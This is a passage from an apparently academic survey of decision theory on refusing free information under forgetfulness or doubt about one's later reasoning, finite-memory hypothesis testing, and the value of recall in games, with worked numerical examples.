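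The remedy can fail when the information restores only part of what the agent has forgotten. In the earlier example with two choices between left and right, suppose the agent cannot tell which choice it is making. If it expects to choose the same way both times, it will go right and receive 2. Suppose it then gets a clock that shows which choice it is making, but it still cannot remember what it chose first. It can now get stuck choosing left both times, for a payoff of 1. A small chance of mistakes does not change this, because left is clearly the best response when the other choice is almost always left. The clock adds this danger only for an agent that previously expected to choose the same way both times. An agent that took its other choice as given could already get stuck on left without a clock.

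Commitment removes all these bad equilibria. The gardener can resolve in the morning to plant tomatoes and water them whatever the label says, and the agent with the clock can resolve to go right both times. Such a resolution works only if it outlasts the forgetting and covers situations the agent does not expect to meet, such as the tomato label in the gardener's bad equilibrium. Refusing the information is sometimes just as good. The gardener gets 10 whether he turns down the label or accepts it with his plan fixed. In the coin example, however, refusing to look is worth 2 to the agent, while looking and keeping to its plan is worth 3.

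## Deciding whether refusal is rational when the agent distrusts its later reasoning

An agent that cannot bind its later self has to judge how far to trust it. Often it will know only that it might forget something or depart from its plan. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that Good's proof does not cover an agent with even a small doubt of this kind. The proof adds up the payoffs of the actions the agent will take after each signal, and the agent can work out this sum before looking only if it is certain that it will update by conditioning. An agent that doubts this is not covered, even if it does in fact always condition.

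Neth argues that a reasonable person should have some doubt about whether she will condition on what she learns. Whether she will is an empirical question, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have found that people neglect base rates and expect a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads. If she gave such failures a probability of zero, conditioning could never raise it, so she would have to remain certain of her own good reasoning even after learning that she had taken a drug that impairs it.

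### How much doubt justifies refusal

In Neth's example, someone will toss a coin twice and Ann can bet on the second toss. She can decide now, or see the first toss for free and then decide. Suppose she knows that the coin is fair, and every bet wins $1 or loses $2. She would decline now, and should still decline after seeing the first toss. But she thinks there is a probability ε that seeing it will lead her to commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then value a bet on that outcome at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 dollars, although by her present probabilities it loses 50 cents on average. Looking therefore lowers her expected winnings by ε/2 dollars. Since seeing the first toss cannot help her, any positive ε is a reason to refuse.

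In a second version, the information is useful. Ann does not know the coin's bias, and she thinks the second toss will match the first with probability 2/3. She fears that after seeing the first toss she will overreact and raise this probability to 0.95. She can make a small or a large bet on either side.

| Bet that the second toss matches the first | Wins | Loses | Worth at 2/3 | Worth at 0.95 |
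|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 | $1 | $0.33 | $0.90 |
| Large | $2 | $10 | −$2.00 | $1.40 |

Without looking, she can do no better than break even. If she looks and conditions, she makes the small bet and gains 33 cents on average. If she overreacts, she makes the large one, which by her present probabilities loses $2 on average. Looking is worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε = (1 − 7ε)/3,

so she should refuse if ε is above 1/7, or about 14 per cent. At 5 per cent, looking is worth 22 cents to her, and at 20 per cent it costs her 13 cents. (Neth has her confidence rise only to 0.9, but at that figure the two bets are worth exactly the same, so she needs to overreact a little more to prefer the large one.) In general, if sound reasoning would gain G and a lapse would lose L, refusal begins at ε = G/(G + L).

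To cover such cases, Neth separates the probabilities that choose the action from the probabilities that evaluate it. The agent's later probabilities determine what it will do, and its present ones determine how good that is. Provided that lapses are no more likely when they would help than when they would hurt, his general value of information is

V = Σ p(e) × Σ p(choose a | e) × EU(a | e) − max EU(a),

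where the outer sum runs over the signals and the inner sum over the actions. If the agent is certain that it will condition, this reduces to Good's formula. Otherwise it can be negative, and under the same proviso it is never higher than Good's figure. The proviso excludes an agent whose departures from conditioning are a kind of clairvoyance, such as sensing how the next toss will land.

Neth also proves that any doubt makes free information harmful for some decision. Suppose the agent's conditional probability for an event is 2/3, but it might adopt 0.70 after the signal. A bet that wins $32 or loses $68 breaks even at 0.68. By the agent's current probabilities, taking this bet after the signal loses $1.33 on average, but at 0.70 the agent would expect to gain $2 and would accept it. An agent can have such doubt without expecting any lapse, if it is unsure whether conditioning is the right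 rule. As with the refinement test, though, the result guarantees only that a harmful bet exists. Ann's doubt of 5 per cent, for example, did not make looking harmful for the bets she actually had.

### Forgetting as a failure to condition

An agent that loses a certainty has not conditioned, so displacement is a special case of Neth's problem. Take the agent that knows bit A, may look at an independent bit B, and will then have to name both, receiving 1 for A and x for B. Suppose it has a probability ε of forgetting A if it looks. Without looking, it expects 1 + x/2. If it looks, it expects 1 + x if it remembers A and 1/2 + x if it does not. The value of looking is

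(1 − ε)(1 + x) + ε(1/2 + x) − (1 + x/2) = (x − ε)/2.

The agent should refuse the information when ε, its probability of forgetting, is greater than x, the value of B as a fraction of the value of A. If B is worth a tenth as much as A, the agent should refuse when the risk of forgetting is above 10 per cent. If the agent is certain to forget, ε is 1 and it should look only if B is worth more than A, which matches the earlier result.

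Ann's later self reasons fallaciously from what it knows, whereas an agent that has forgotten A may reason flawlessly from what it remembers. This difference matters for blame, but Neth's formula treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the probability of each later action. His model assumes that the agent is certain of the signal after learning it. If the agent might forget the signal too, we can still calculate the value of looking by averaging over what it will do in each state.

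Neth compares learning first with choosing now, which raises a more practical difficulty. If the agent looks at B, time passes before it bets, and A might have faded in that time anyway. Refusing B would then help only if the agent could also bet at once. So ε should be the extra risk of forgetting A from looking at B, compared with whatever the agent would do if it refused.

### When every self reasons correctly

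In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) constructs a case in which the agent should refuse free information even though it is certain that it will condition and maximise expected utility. The case modifies his example of a wall that may be red and may be made of sandalwood. In this variant, the agent has ruled out that its sight and smell will both mislead it, so only three states remain.

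| Wall | Probability | States left open after looking and smelling | Later probability of red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | 0.99 | Red sandalwood | 1 |
| White sandalwood under red light | 0.005 | Red or white sandalwood | 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood with perfume | 0.005 | Red sandalwood or red ordinary wood | 0.995 |

Whatever the wall is like, the agent becomes more confident that it is red sandalwood. Das calls an inquiry biased if the agent is certain that it will raise the probability of some proposition. The bias leads to a loss when the agent must choose between $992.50 and a ticket that pays $1,000 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before looking, the agent values the ticket at $990 and takes the cash. After looking, it values the ticket at about $995 or more in every state, so it takes the ticket. Looking therefore costs it $2.50 on average. Das proves that the same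 method works for any biased inquiry. The sure payment, as a fraction of the prize, has to lie between the agent's present probability and the lowest one it might later have.

The case depends on a failure of negative introspection at a single time. If the wall is white sandalwood, the agent does not know that the wall is red. But the agent cannot tell that it lacks this knowledge, because it thinks the wall might be red sandalwood, in which case it would know that the wall was red. If the agent could list what it does and does not know, it could work out which of the three states it is in.

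This failure differs from a failure of historical negative introspection, the principle that an agent remembers what it earlier did not know. The agent at the wall satisfies that principle. It has forgotten nothing, and its earlier information was partitional because, before it looked, it had no information that could distinguish the three states. The coin-watcher knows at each date what it then knows and does not know, but later it cannot tell what it did not know earlier. An agent can have either failure without the other, so testing has to cover both its memory of past ignorance and its present self-knowledge.

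Failed introspection is not always harmful. If a single wall may be red or white, an agent that draws no conclusion from seeing white still does better by looking. Das shows which failures create bias, assuming that the agent learns only truths and knows what it knows. Two states must both leave some third state open, while no state leaves both of those two open. This happens when an agent has two sources, either of which can fail silently, but never both at once. The agent cannot avoid the mistake by noticing which option it is about to take, because it takes the ticket in every state.

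Someone who wants to defend the value of free information could deny that evidence ever includes facts about walls, and limit it to how things seem to the agent. Das replies that a person can misjudge even that. For example, someone who puts her hand under a tap expecting hot water may mistake the sensation of cold for heat for a few seconds. Another option is a different updating rule, discussed by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield in 2017, in which the agent conditions on the fact that it has this evidence and no other. Das objects that the agent at the white wall would then have to conclude that the wall is white, even though it has ruled out only states in which the wall is *not* red sandalwood, which ought to make red sandalwood more likely.

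For memory, the strength of this objection depends on whether the agent can detect the gap. If she keeps a notebook for each of two machines and one is blank, she can see that and take it into account. But if her mind fills the gap with a false sense of remembering, she is like someone under a trick lamp, and the better rule doesn't help because she can't tell when to apply it.

### Making the act depend on an answer

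Ahmed and Salow propose a different rule in *Don't Look Now* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2019). They hold that looking before acting is rational if and only if it is a way to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Das agrees that their rule holds in the cases that refute Good's, such as the unmarked clock.

Ann can follow this advice without trusting herself. Before the first toss, she can give a friend written instructions to place a small bet for her on whichever side comes up first. Because the bet then matches the toss, she gains 33 cents on average, whatever ε is, without having to see the toss. If she looks for herself, she gets the same average gain only if she then places the bet her friend would have placed.

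The difference is sharper at the unmarked clock. A machine that read the hand exactly and bought the winning ticket, odd or even, would gain 40 cents every time. The agent's glance also makes its choice of ticket depend on whether the number is odd, but in the wrong direction. So it is not enough for the act to depend on the true answer; it must also be the best act given that answer.

The advice also explains displacement. When an agent knows A and has to name it, its act already depends on the answer to the right question. If it looks at B and forgets A, its act will depend on B instead. But the agent cannot use the advice to find out whether a particular look will produce the right dependence. It still has to predict what it will do, as in Neth's formula.

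### Refusal as a sign of a defect

Many decision theorists have treated aversion to free information as irrational. Neth lists several who cite this aversion as an objection to rivals of expected utility theory. Wakker argued in 1988 that agents who violate one of the theory's axioms will sometimes reject free information, and concluded that violating it is irrational. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected in 2009 to theories that allow for aversion to ambiguity, on the grounds that these theories justify refusing information in ways most economists would find "absurd or irrational".

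Neth replies that expected utility theory itself recommends refusal to anyone who doubts her later reasoning, so its defenders cannot fault rival theories for recommending it. This weakens the objection, but they can restate it. Ann refuses because she might break the rules she now accepts, whereas an agent that judges bets by the worst probability in its set may refuse even when it is certain that it will follow its own rules, as in the example with the coin of unknown bias. A defender of expected utility could therefore say that a theory is defective if someone certain that they will obey it would still refuse free information. Ann's case does not answer this version of the objection, but Das's does if he is right about evidence, because the agent at the wall is certain that it will obey expected utility theory and conditioning.

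Another objection is that Ann herself is irrational. Neth agrees that committing the gambler's fallacy is irrational but denies that expecting to commit it is. All her friends may have committed it, and she may have good reason to think she is like them. She can fully intend to condition on what she learns and still think she might fail, just as a runner can plan to finish a ten-kilometre race while admitting that she may not. Similarly, a teacher may think that a student's earlier A is weak evidence about the present essay, but still prefer to mark the essay without seeing the name in case she gives the A too much weight.

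### Deferring to an earlier self

Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, argues that a forgetful agent need not accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. An example illustrates this further worry about memory loss. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that tomorrow will be cloudy, so she accepts a bet that wins £2 if it is cloudy and loses £9 if it is not. She then forgets the forecast, and her confidence falls to one half. A bookmaker offers her a second bet that loses £5 if it is cloudy and wins £5 if it is not. This seems fair to her, but if she takes both bets, she loses £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it is not.

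Bradley asks whether the agent would take the second bet if she knew that the two bets together guaranteed a loss. She could then infer that she had earlier bet on cloud, and so had been more confident of cloud than she is now. Her earlier self was better informed, so she should move back towards that opinion. She does not need to know exactly what it was, because the second bet is worth 5 − 10p to her, where p is her probability of cloud, and she will decline if p rises above one half. If neither she nor the bookmaker remembers which way her opinion has shifted, the bookmaker does not know which bet to offer.

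Deference protects her only if her two selves agree about which is better placed. Bradley contrasts forgetting with a conversion, after which each self regards the other's reasoning as mistaken. Neither will defer, and a bookmaker can exploit them even if both know every bet in advance. On his view, coherence over time requires the selves to agree about which is better placed and the worse-placed self to defer, but it does not require the agent to keep its beliefs.

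Free information would regain its value to Ann if her later self deferred to her earlier conditional probability of 2/3, because she would then make the small bet and gain 33 cents. But while she is overreacting she may see no reason to defer, which makes her lapse more like a conversion than like forgetting.

Deference is much less useful to the agent that has forgotten bit A. This agent knows that its earlier self was better informed and would gladly adopt its opinion, but it no longer knows what that opinion was. It can only average over what its earlier self might have believed, which gives one half for an independent bit. It will avoid a certain loss to Bradley's bookmaker but still lose the 0.5 that knowing A was worth. To recover that, it would need some record of its earlier opinion, such as a note or a betting slip. Immunity to certain loss is therefore a weaker property than immunity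 to harm from free information.

### Keeping information and keeping beliefs

Deference is a remedy for information already lost. Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, defends norms against losing it in the first place. Under the strongest norm she considers, an agent should change its beliefs only by updating on new evidence. Her opponents hold that rationality concerns only an agent's state at one moment. One of them, Timothy Williamson, has written that forgetting is not irrational but just unfortunate. Carr replies that these opponents would have to excuse anyone who discards evidence. Suppose a man with firm views on capital punishment reads a study that is evidence against them, loses every belief about the study, and remains as confident as before. His beliefs may be perfectly consistent at each moment, so the fault appears only when we compare what he learned with what he believes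 later.

Carr accepts that no human being can meet such a norm but thinks it still applies. She compares it to traffic law, which requires drivers not to get speeding tickets, requires those who get them to pay, and requires those who don't pay to appear in court. Someone who cannot meet one requirement still has to meet the next. Similarly, an agent that cannot avoid forgetting can fall short of the ideal and still manage its limitations better or worse. On this view, refusing information that would displace something more important seems to be a way of managing those limitations well, much as paying the ticket is the next requirement for a driver who gets one.

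Carr also considers whether an agent may ever give up information to gain other information. In her example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads three times in four. You have seen it land heads, and a colleague knows whether it is biased. You can exchange your knowledge for hers, but you cannot have both. Carr measures accuracy by squared error. Your expected error is 0.48 if you keep your knowledge and 0.275 if you exchange it. Had the coin landed tails, you should have kept your knowledge, since tails is fairly strong evidence that the coin is fair. Carr leaves open whether an ideal agent would make the exchange. A strict norm would forbid it, while a more liberal one would permit changes of belief that raise expected accuracy.

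However, expected accuracy cannot settle whether to refuse, because the exchange is another form of the two-bit problem and its value depends on the bet. Suppose you will receive $1 for correctly naming whether the coin is biased. After seeing heads, you give bias a probability of 0.6, so the exchange raises your expected payoff from 60 cents to $1. If you have to name how the coin landed instead, you are certain to win the $1 if you keep what you know. After the exchange, you will say heads if the coin is biased and have to guess if it is fair, so your expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 cents. You would then do better to refuse the exchange, even though it makes your beliefs more accurate overall. The strict norm does not help an agent with limited memory make this choice, because an agent that could obey the norm would keep its own knowledge when it gained its colleague's and so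 would never face the choice.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that beliefs should sometimes outlast the evidence for them. In his central example, you build an exact duplicate of your own brain in a vat. Once you switch it on, it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On a common view of evidence, your evidence no longer favors your being the person over your being the duplicate, so you should become unsure whether you ever went to school. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, since you have learned nothing that you previously thought relevant to the question. If you were going to become unsure, he could sell you a ticket beforehand for 90 cents that pays $1 if you once went to school, then buy it back afterward for 60 cents.

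Free information keeps its value if an agent can retain a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. An agent that forgets how it learned A but stays certain of A loses nothing on a bet about A. The Monty Hall contestant who kept only a card could have forgotten the host's rule and still chosen well if she had written down her probability of 2/3 for door 2. An agent that is about to lose its evidence should therefore store its conclusion and its confidence in it, if it knows which question it will have to answer.

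Sometimes an agent cannot keep the belief. In another of Schwarz's cases, someone has hidden a treasure in a red, a green or a blue chest, each with probability 1/3. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure on either day, someone resets your mind that night to the state it would have been in had the chest been empty. On Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. If you trusted these memories, you would be almost certain that the treasure was in the blue chest, and you might pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is there. On average you would lose about 27 cents.

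Counting only genuine memories as evidence doesn't avoid this problem. Your evidence would then support blue completely if the treasure is in the blue chest, and give blue a probability of one half otherwise. It would raise the probability of blue in every state, just as Das's inquiry does for red sandalwood. Schwarz says you should instead expect the tampering and give each chest a probability of 1/3 on Wednesday, whatever you seem to remember. You would then decline the ticket, and looking into the chests would do no harm, though it would be worth nothing for Wednesday's bet. This restores Good's guarantee that free information never has negative value, but it doesn't recover the information lost to tampering.

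Schwarz and Carr both think that an ideal agent would never forget. Schwarz adds that forgetting may be rational for creatures with limited memory, because what a norm requires can depend on what is feasible. Both views are compatible with the claim that a forgetful agent should sometimes refuse free information.

### Plan, moment and conduct

Much of the disagreement comes from judging the same refusal by different standards. Suppose Ann has a 20 per cent risk of overreacting. We can judge her refusal by the best plan available to someone in her position, by what each of her selves believes when it chooses, or by what she can foresee herself doing.

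| What we judge | Value of looking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The plan "look, then make the small bet" | $0.33 | She should look, and refusing shows a defect |
| Each choice, by her probabilities at that moment | −$0.13 by her probabilities now | Refusing is rational now, and we judge the later bet separately |
| Her foreseeable conduct | −$0.13 | She should refuse |

Neth judges whether refusal is rational by what the agent will foreseeably do. Ann, the agent in his example, is what decision theorists call a sophisticated chooser, someone who treats her own later choices as facts to predict. When she decides whether to look at the information, she cannot also choose to reason well afterwards. Someone who judges by the plan she could follow would count "look and then reason well" among her options. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether a person should accept a task that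 she could do well but foreseeably won't.

Those who judge an agent's rationality separately at each moment agree with Neth about the refusal, since Ann's current probabilities include her predictions about herself. If an agent looks at B and forgets A, they find no fault with its later guess as long as the guess fits what it then knows. Carr and Schwarz judge the whole process, and they fault it for losing something an ideal agent would have kept. Das's case is harder for everyone. If he is right, the earlier self has good reason to stop the later self from choosing, even though the later self does nothing wrong at the moment it takes the ticket and there is no lapse between the two choices.

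Foreseeable conduct is the right standard for an agent that has to answer the offer, because the payoff depends on what the agent will actually do. The plan's value is still useful, because it shows how much the agent could gain by making itself more reliable. With a 20 per cent risk, Ann gains nothing by refusing and 33 cents by handing the slip to a friend who will follow it, so she should pay up to 33 cents for that friend's help. Refusing is rational for her only if she has no such friend and no other way to hold herself to the small bet for less than 33 cents. An agent that wants to refuse because it is unreliable should first check whether a written instruction would make it reliable.

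## Choosing which evidence to keep when memory has few states

A written instruction helps an agent that knows what evidence is coming and which question it must answer. If the evidence arrives in a long stream, the agent cannot keep all of it, so it needs a standing rule for what to store.

Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random. One lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The agent watches a long series of tosses and must then say which coin was picked. With unlimited memory, it could count heads and tails, and its chance of error would shrink towards zero.

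An agent with *finite-state memory* is always in one of m memory states, numbered 1 to m. Its rule specifies an answer for each state and, for each combination of current state and signal, the next state, which may be chosen at random. The agent can return to a state without knowing it has been there before, so it is absentminded in the same sense as the driver and, like him, can gain by randomising.

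Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) note in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that the number of states needed to count both tosses and heads grows with the square of the number of tosses. An agent that counts this way needs ten states for three tosses, and the majority of three tosses points to the wrong coin 35 per cent of the time. The best rules with ten states are wrong less than 3 per cent of the time.

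### The lowest error that m states allow

The likelihood ratio of a signal is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Heads has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and tails has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Let g be the largest ratio divided by the smallest, which is 2.25 here. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, proved that for two equally likely hypotheses the lowest achievable long-run error is

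1 / (1 + g^((m−1)/2)).

For the two coins this is 0.40 with two states, about 0.31 with three and about 0.16 with five. The agent needs thirteen states to get it below 0.01.

Their general formula covers any prior probabilities π0 and π1:

[2√(π0 π1 g^(m−1)) − 1] / (g^(m−1) − 1).

The formula reduces to the simpler one when π0 = π1 = 1/2. It holds only if g^(m−1) is at least the ratio of the larger prior to the smaller. If the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that it has the first coin, that ratio is 9. With three states, g² is only about 5.1, so the agent can do no better than always name the first coin, which gives an error of 10 per cent. Free tosses don't help it, even if the supply is endless. A fourth state reduces the error to 9.9 per cent, and a fifth to 8.3 per cent.

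Berg and colleagues sketch the proof that no rule can beat the formula:

1. In the long run the agent spends some share of its time in each state, and the shares depend on which coin it is watching. For each state, divide the share under one coin by the share under the other. This ratio measures how much the state reveals about the coin.
2. Arrange the states in order of this ratio. From one state to the next, it can rise by a factor of g at most.
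3. The ratio in the last state is therefore at most g^(m−1) times the ratio in the first.
4. If α and β are the agent's error rates with the two coins, it follows that αβ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β)/g^(m−1).
5. The larger error is smallest when α = β, and solving for it gives the formula.

A simple counter that moves up one state on heads and down one on tails shows where the factor g comes from. Over a long run, it must move up from any state about as often as it moves back down from the next. With the heads-biased coin, it moves up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, so it spends 1.5 times as long in the higher state as in the lower one. With the other coin, it spends two-thirds as long there. The ratio of time spent in a state with the heads-biased coin to time spent there with the other coin is therefore multiplied by 1.5 ÷ (2/3) = 2.25 with each state up.

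### Why good rules seldom leave the end states

The simple counter does not reach the lowest possible error. A three-state counter, for example, stays in its end state when a toss would move it further. The agent names the heads-biased coin in state 3, names the other coin in state 1, and guesses in state 2. If the coin is biased towards heads, the agent spends time in states 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 1 : 1.5 : 2.25. It is wrong whenever it is in state 1 and half the time in state 2, so its error is 1.75/4.75, or about 37 per cent. It spends almost a third of its time in state 2, where its memory favours neither coin.

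In Hellman and Cover's solution, when the agent is in an end state and a toss points away from it, the agent moves only with a small probability δ. The proportions of time in the three states become 1 : 1.5δ : 2.25. The agent spends less time in the middle, but the balance between the ends is unchanged because the chance of leaving each one falls by the same factor. As δ approaches zero, the error approaches 1/3.25, or about 31 per cent, which matches the formula.

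But δ cannot be zero, because an agent that never left an end state would stay in the first one it reached. Starting from the middle of three states, it would decide after one toss and be wrong 40 per cent of the time. In the long run a smaller positive δ is always better, so there is no best rule, though rules can come as close to the limit as one likes.

The table gives the long-run error for the two coins. In the last column the agent starts in the middle state.

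| States | Leaves an end on every opposing toss | Leaves on 1 in 100 | Lowest possible | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.308 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.165 |

With five states and δ at 1 in 100, the agent spends almost 99 per cent of its time in the two end states, and fewer than 2 tosses in 100 change its memory, compared with 74 in 100 for the simple counter. The tosses it ignores are just as informative as the ones it stored earlier. But storing a single opposing toss would move it to a state where its answers are worse, and the move helps only if enough further tosses take it to the other end.

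This agent is slow to correct an error. If it settles at the wrong end, it takes about 400 tosses on average to reach the right one. Hellman and Cover's formula applies to the limit of an endless series, so an agent that has to answer after twenty tosses may do better with the simple counter.

When there are more than two kinds of signal, a near-optimal agent also ignores the weaker kinds and changes its memory state only on signals with the highest or lowest likelihood ratio. If it sometimes saw a toss and sometimes heard a rumour that was right 55 per cent of the time, it would store none of the rumours. Berg and colleagues call this approach waiting for rare events, because it works best when signals are plentiful and the agent can wait for the most informative ones.

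### Clocks, randomness and changing signals

Hellman and Cover assume that the signals are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the agent uses the same rule at every date. Berg and colleagues report that if the rule can change with the date, three states are enough to make the error as small as one likes. Thomas Cover had earlier found a method that uses four. His agent stores its current guess about a coin's bias and whether the present run of identical tosses is still unbroken. It alternates between looking for an unbroken run of heads and looking for an unbroken run of tails, and changes its guess only when it finds one. The required runs slowly get longer. If they lengthen at the right pace, a coin biased towards heads will keep producing the required runs of heads forever but will eventually stop producing the required runs of tails. The agent needs a clock to know how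 long a run to look for, and the three or four states do not include the clock's memory.

Near-optimal rules also need a source of randomness. An agent could instead leave an end state only after a long run of opposing tosses, but it would need extra states to count the run. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that there is no general limit to how much memory randomising saves. For any number of states m, there are problems in which every m-state rule without randomness does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proved that, for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness, no matter how large the memory already is.

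The assumption of a fixed distribution is less important. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary choose each signal's distribution from a given set after seeing the agent's past states. Suppose the adversary can set the chance of heads anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 under one hypothesis and from 0.3 to 0.4 under the other. Its most damaging choices are 0.6 and 0.4, so the lowest error with five states is still about 0.16. For more complicated sets, their upper and lower bounds on the error differ by at most the effect of one extra state.

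### Behaviour that looks like confirmation bias

An agent that readily takes in evidence until it has a firm view, then ignores almost all later evidence, resembles a person with confirmation bias. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that this behaviour and several related biases can result from making the best use of a small memory. She treats the memory rule as an equilibrium of a game of imperfect recall, in which a separate player controls each memory state in each period.

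*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson 2003), the working paper behind the article, analyzes the case of two equally likely hypotheses and two signals. In every period there is a small fixed chance that the signals stop and the agent has to answer. With this chance of stopping, a best rule exists. The agent starts in the middle and moves one state at a time. The probability that it leaves an end state shrinks as the expected number of signals grows, but more slowly than the chance of stopping, so the agent still has time to correct a mistake. As the chance of stopping approaches zero, the agent's error approaches the value given by Hellman and Cover's formula.

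In state i of m, the agent's beliefs are those of someone who remembers i − 1 heads and m − i tails, so moving up one state replaces a remembered tail with a head. In the highest of five states, the agent in effect remembers four heads and is about 84 per cent confident that the coin favours heads. It then ignores nearly all further evidence. An agent with full memory also stops responding eventually, but only once it is almost certain. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it would put the odds that the coin favours heads at more than 3,000 to one.

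Wilson's agent gives too much weight to early signals in the short run. With three states, the first toss sends it to one end, where it will probably ignore the next several tosses that contradict its view. Over a very long series the effect reverses, because the influence of the starting point wears off and a late run of heads still moves the agent up.

The same evidence can also make two agents disagree more. Suppose each has four memory states. One starts in state 2, leaning slightly towards tails, and the other starts in state 3, leaning slightly towards heads. Both see a tail followed by two heads. The first moves down to state 1 and probably stays there. The second moves down to state 2, then up to 3 and 4. If the first does stay in state 1, each agent ends up more convinced of its original view. Wilson compares this with an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which 24 supporters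 and 24 opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and most became more convinced of their existing views.

The comparison is suggestive, but the example depends on the order of the tosses. If either of the heads comes first, neither agent moves towards tails. Wilson's agent also never treats contrary evidence as support for its own view, as people in such experiments seem to do. Her model shows that limited memory could produce this kind of polarisation, but not that it did so in those students.

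This agent has no reason to depart from its rule once it is in an end state. Wilson proves that every optimal rule in her model is modified multiself consistent, meaning it passes the same test that the driver's best plan passed at the exit. The best rule sometimes leaves an end state after an opposing signal and sometimes stays, so the agent must expect the same payoff from leaving and staying. The proof requires a constant chance of stopping. If the agent knew that only a few signals remained, it might want to change its rule.

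### Evidence left unstored and evidence refused

If an agent in an end state sees an opposing toss and stays in that state, it has received the evidence without storing it. If it looks away instead, it has refused the evidence. Its memory is the same either way, but it has the chance to use the evidence only if it sees the toss.

An agent that can choose its memory rule never gains by refusing a free signal, because it could accept the signal and stay in the same state whatever the signal was. Wilson's results are consistent with this, since the best achievable payoff in her model always rises when the agent can expect more signals.

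Refusing information may do the agent no harm, though. In an end state, an agent that looks at one toss in a hundred, and moves if that toss opposes its view, behaves exactly like one that looks at every toss but moves after only one in a hundred of those that oppose its view. If looking had even a slight drawback, the agent would do better to look at fewer tosses. Stopping altogether would raise a five-state agent's error from about 0.17 to 0.31.

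Refusing information can help an agent that is stuck with a poor rule. Suppose the agent has the simple five-state counter and cannot change how it responds to a toss, but knows which state it is in and can decide whether to look. If it looks at every toss, its error is 0.275. If it refuses 99 tosses in 100 whenever it is in an end state, its error falls to 0.167. It must still accept an occasional toss, because refusing every toss after reaching an end state would give it an error of 0.308, worse than never refusing. Someone who could redesign the counter would get the same improvement without refusing any tosses, by making it slower to leave its end states.

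An agent can also benefit from refusing a signal if taking it in would overwrite information it needs, as when looking at bit B made it forget bit A.

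## Measuring how much recall is worth

An agent can protect what it knows by refusing a signal, or it can get a better memory and keep both the signal and what it already knew. Whether a better memory is worth getting depends on how much better the agent could do with it.

### The value of recall as a ratio

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* measures this with a ratio:

value of recall = (best payoff with perfect recall) / (best payoff with the agent's actual memory).

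The upper figure comes from the perfect-recall refinement, which restores only what the agent once knew. The refinement keeps two nodes of an information set together if the agent passed through the same earlier information sets and took the same actions there on the way to both, and separates them otherwise.

The absent-minded driver's record is empty at the first exit and has one entry at the second, showing that he continued at an exit. The refinement therefore separates the two exits, so he can continue at the first, leave at the second and get a payoff of 4. His best payoff without recall is 4/3, so the value of recall is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

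A ratio allows comparison between problems with different units, but it depends on where the payoff scale starts. If every outcome paid the driver 1 more, the ratio would be 5 ÷ (7/3), or about 2.14, although recall would still gain him 8/3. This is why the definition requires payoffs that are never negative. An agent deciding what to pay for a better memory should look at the difference in payoffs.

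An example in the same paper shows by how much perfect information would overstate what memory contributes. Someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. If it lands heads, the agent chooses left or right once, and right pays 1. If it lands tails, the agent chooses twice, and left followed by right pays 3. Everything else pays nothing. The agent cannot tell any of these choices apart, so if it goes left with probability *p*, it expects

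½(1 − *p*) + ½ × 3*p*(1 − *p*) = ½(1 − *p*)(1 + 3*p*).

The best *p* is 1/3, which gives an average of 2/3. With perfect recall, the agent knows at the second choice that it has already gone left, but at the first it doesn't know how the coin landed. Its best plan is to go left and then right, for an average of 3/2. With perfect information, it would also see the coin and average (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

| | Best payoff | Divided by the payoff with actual memory |
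|---|---|---|
| Actual memory | 2/3 | 1 |
| Perfect recall | 3/2 | 9/4 |
| Perfect information | 2 | 3 |

The agent never saw the coin, so even perfect memory could not raise the ratio from 9/4 to 3. The two refinements are the same in the driver's problem, which has no chance moves.

### Chance moves and absentmindedness

A lone planner loses nothing by forgetting if its problem has no chance moves and it is not absentminded. It can pick the best outcome in the tree and take the actions that lead there. These actions never conflict, because the path enters each information set at most once. Any loss therefore requires chance moves, absentmindedness or both, and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* bounds the effect of each.

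To reach a particular outcome, an absentminded agent can mix its actions in the proportions that the path requires. The driver's way home requires him to continue once and exit once, so he can do each with probability one half, which gets him home one time in four. Call this probability the outcome's coefficient. It is 1/4 for home and 1 for the motel, which he can reach for certain by always continuing. Without chance moves, the value of recall is at most

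(highest payoff) / (highest product of coefficient and payoff).

For the driver, both home and the motel give a product of 1, so the bound is 4/1 = 4. The true value is 3. The bound is loose because it includes only the payoff from reaching home, not the payoff from trips that end at the motel. If the motel paid nothing, his best payoff would be 1 and the value of recall would be exactly 4.

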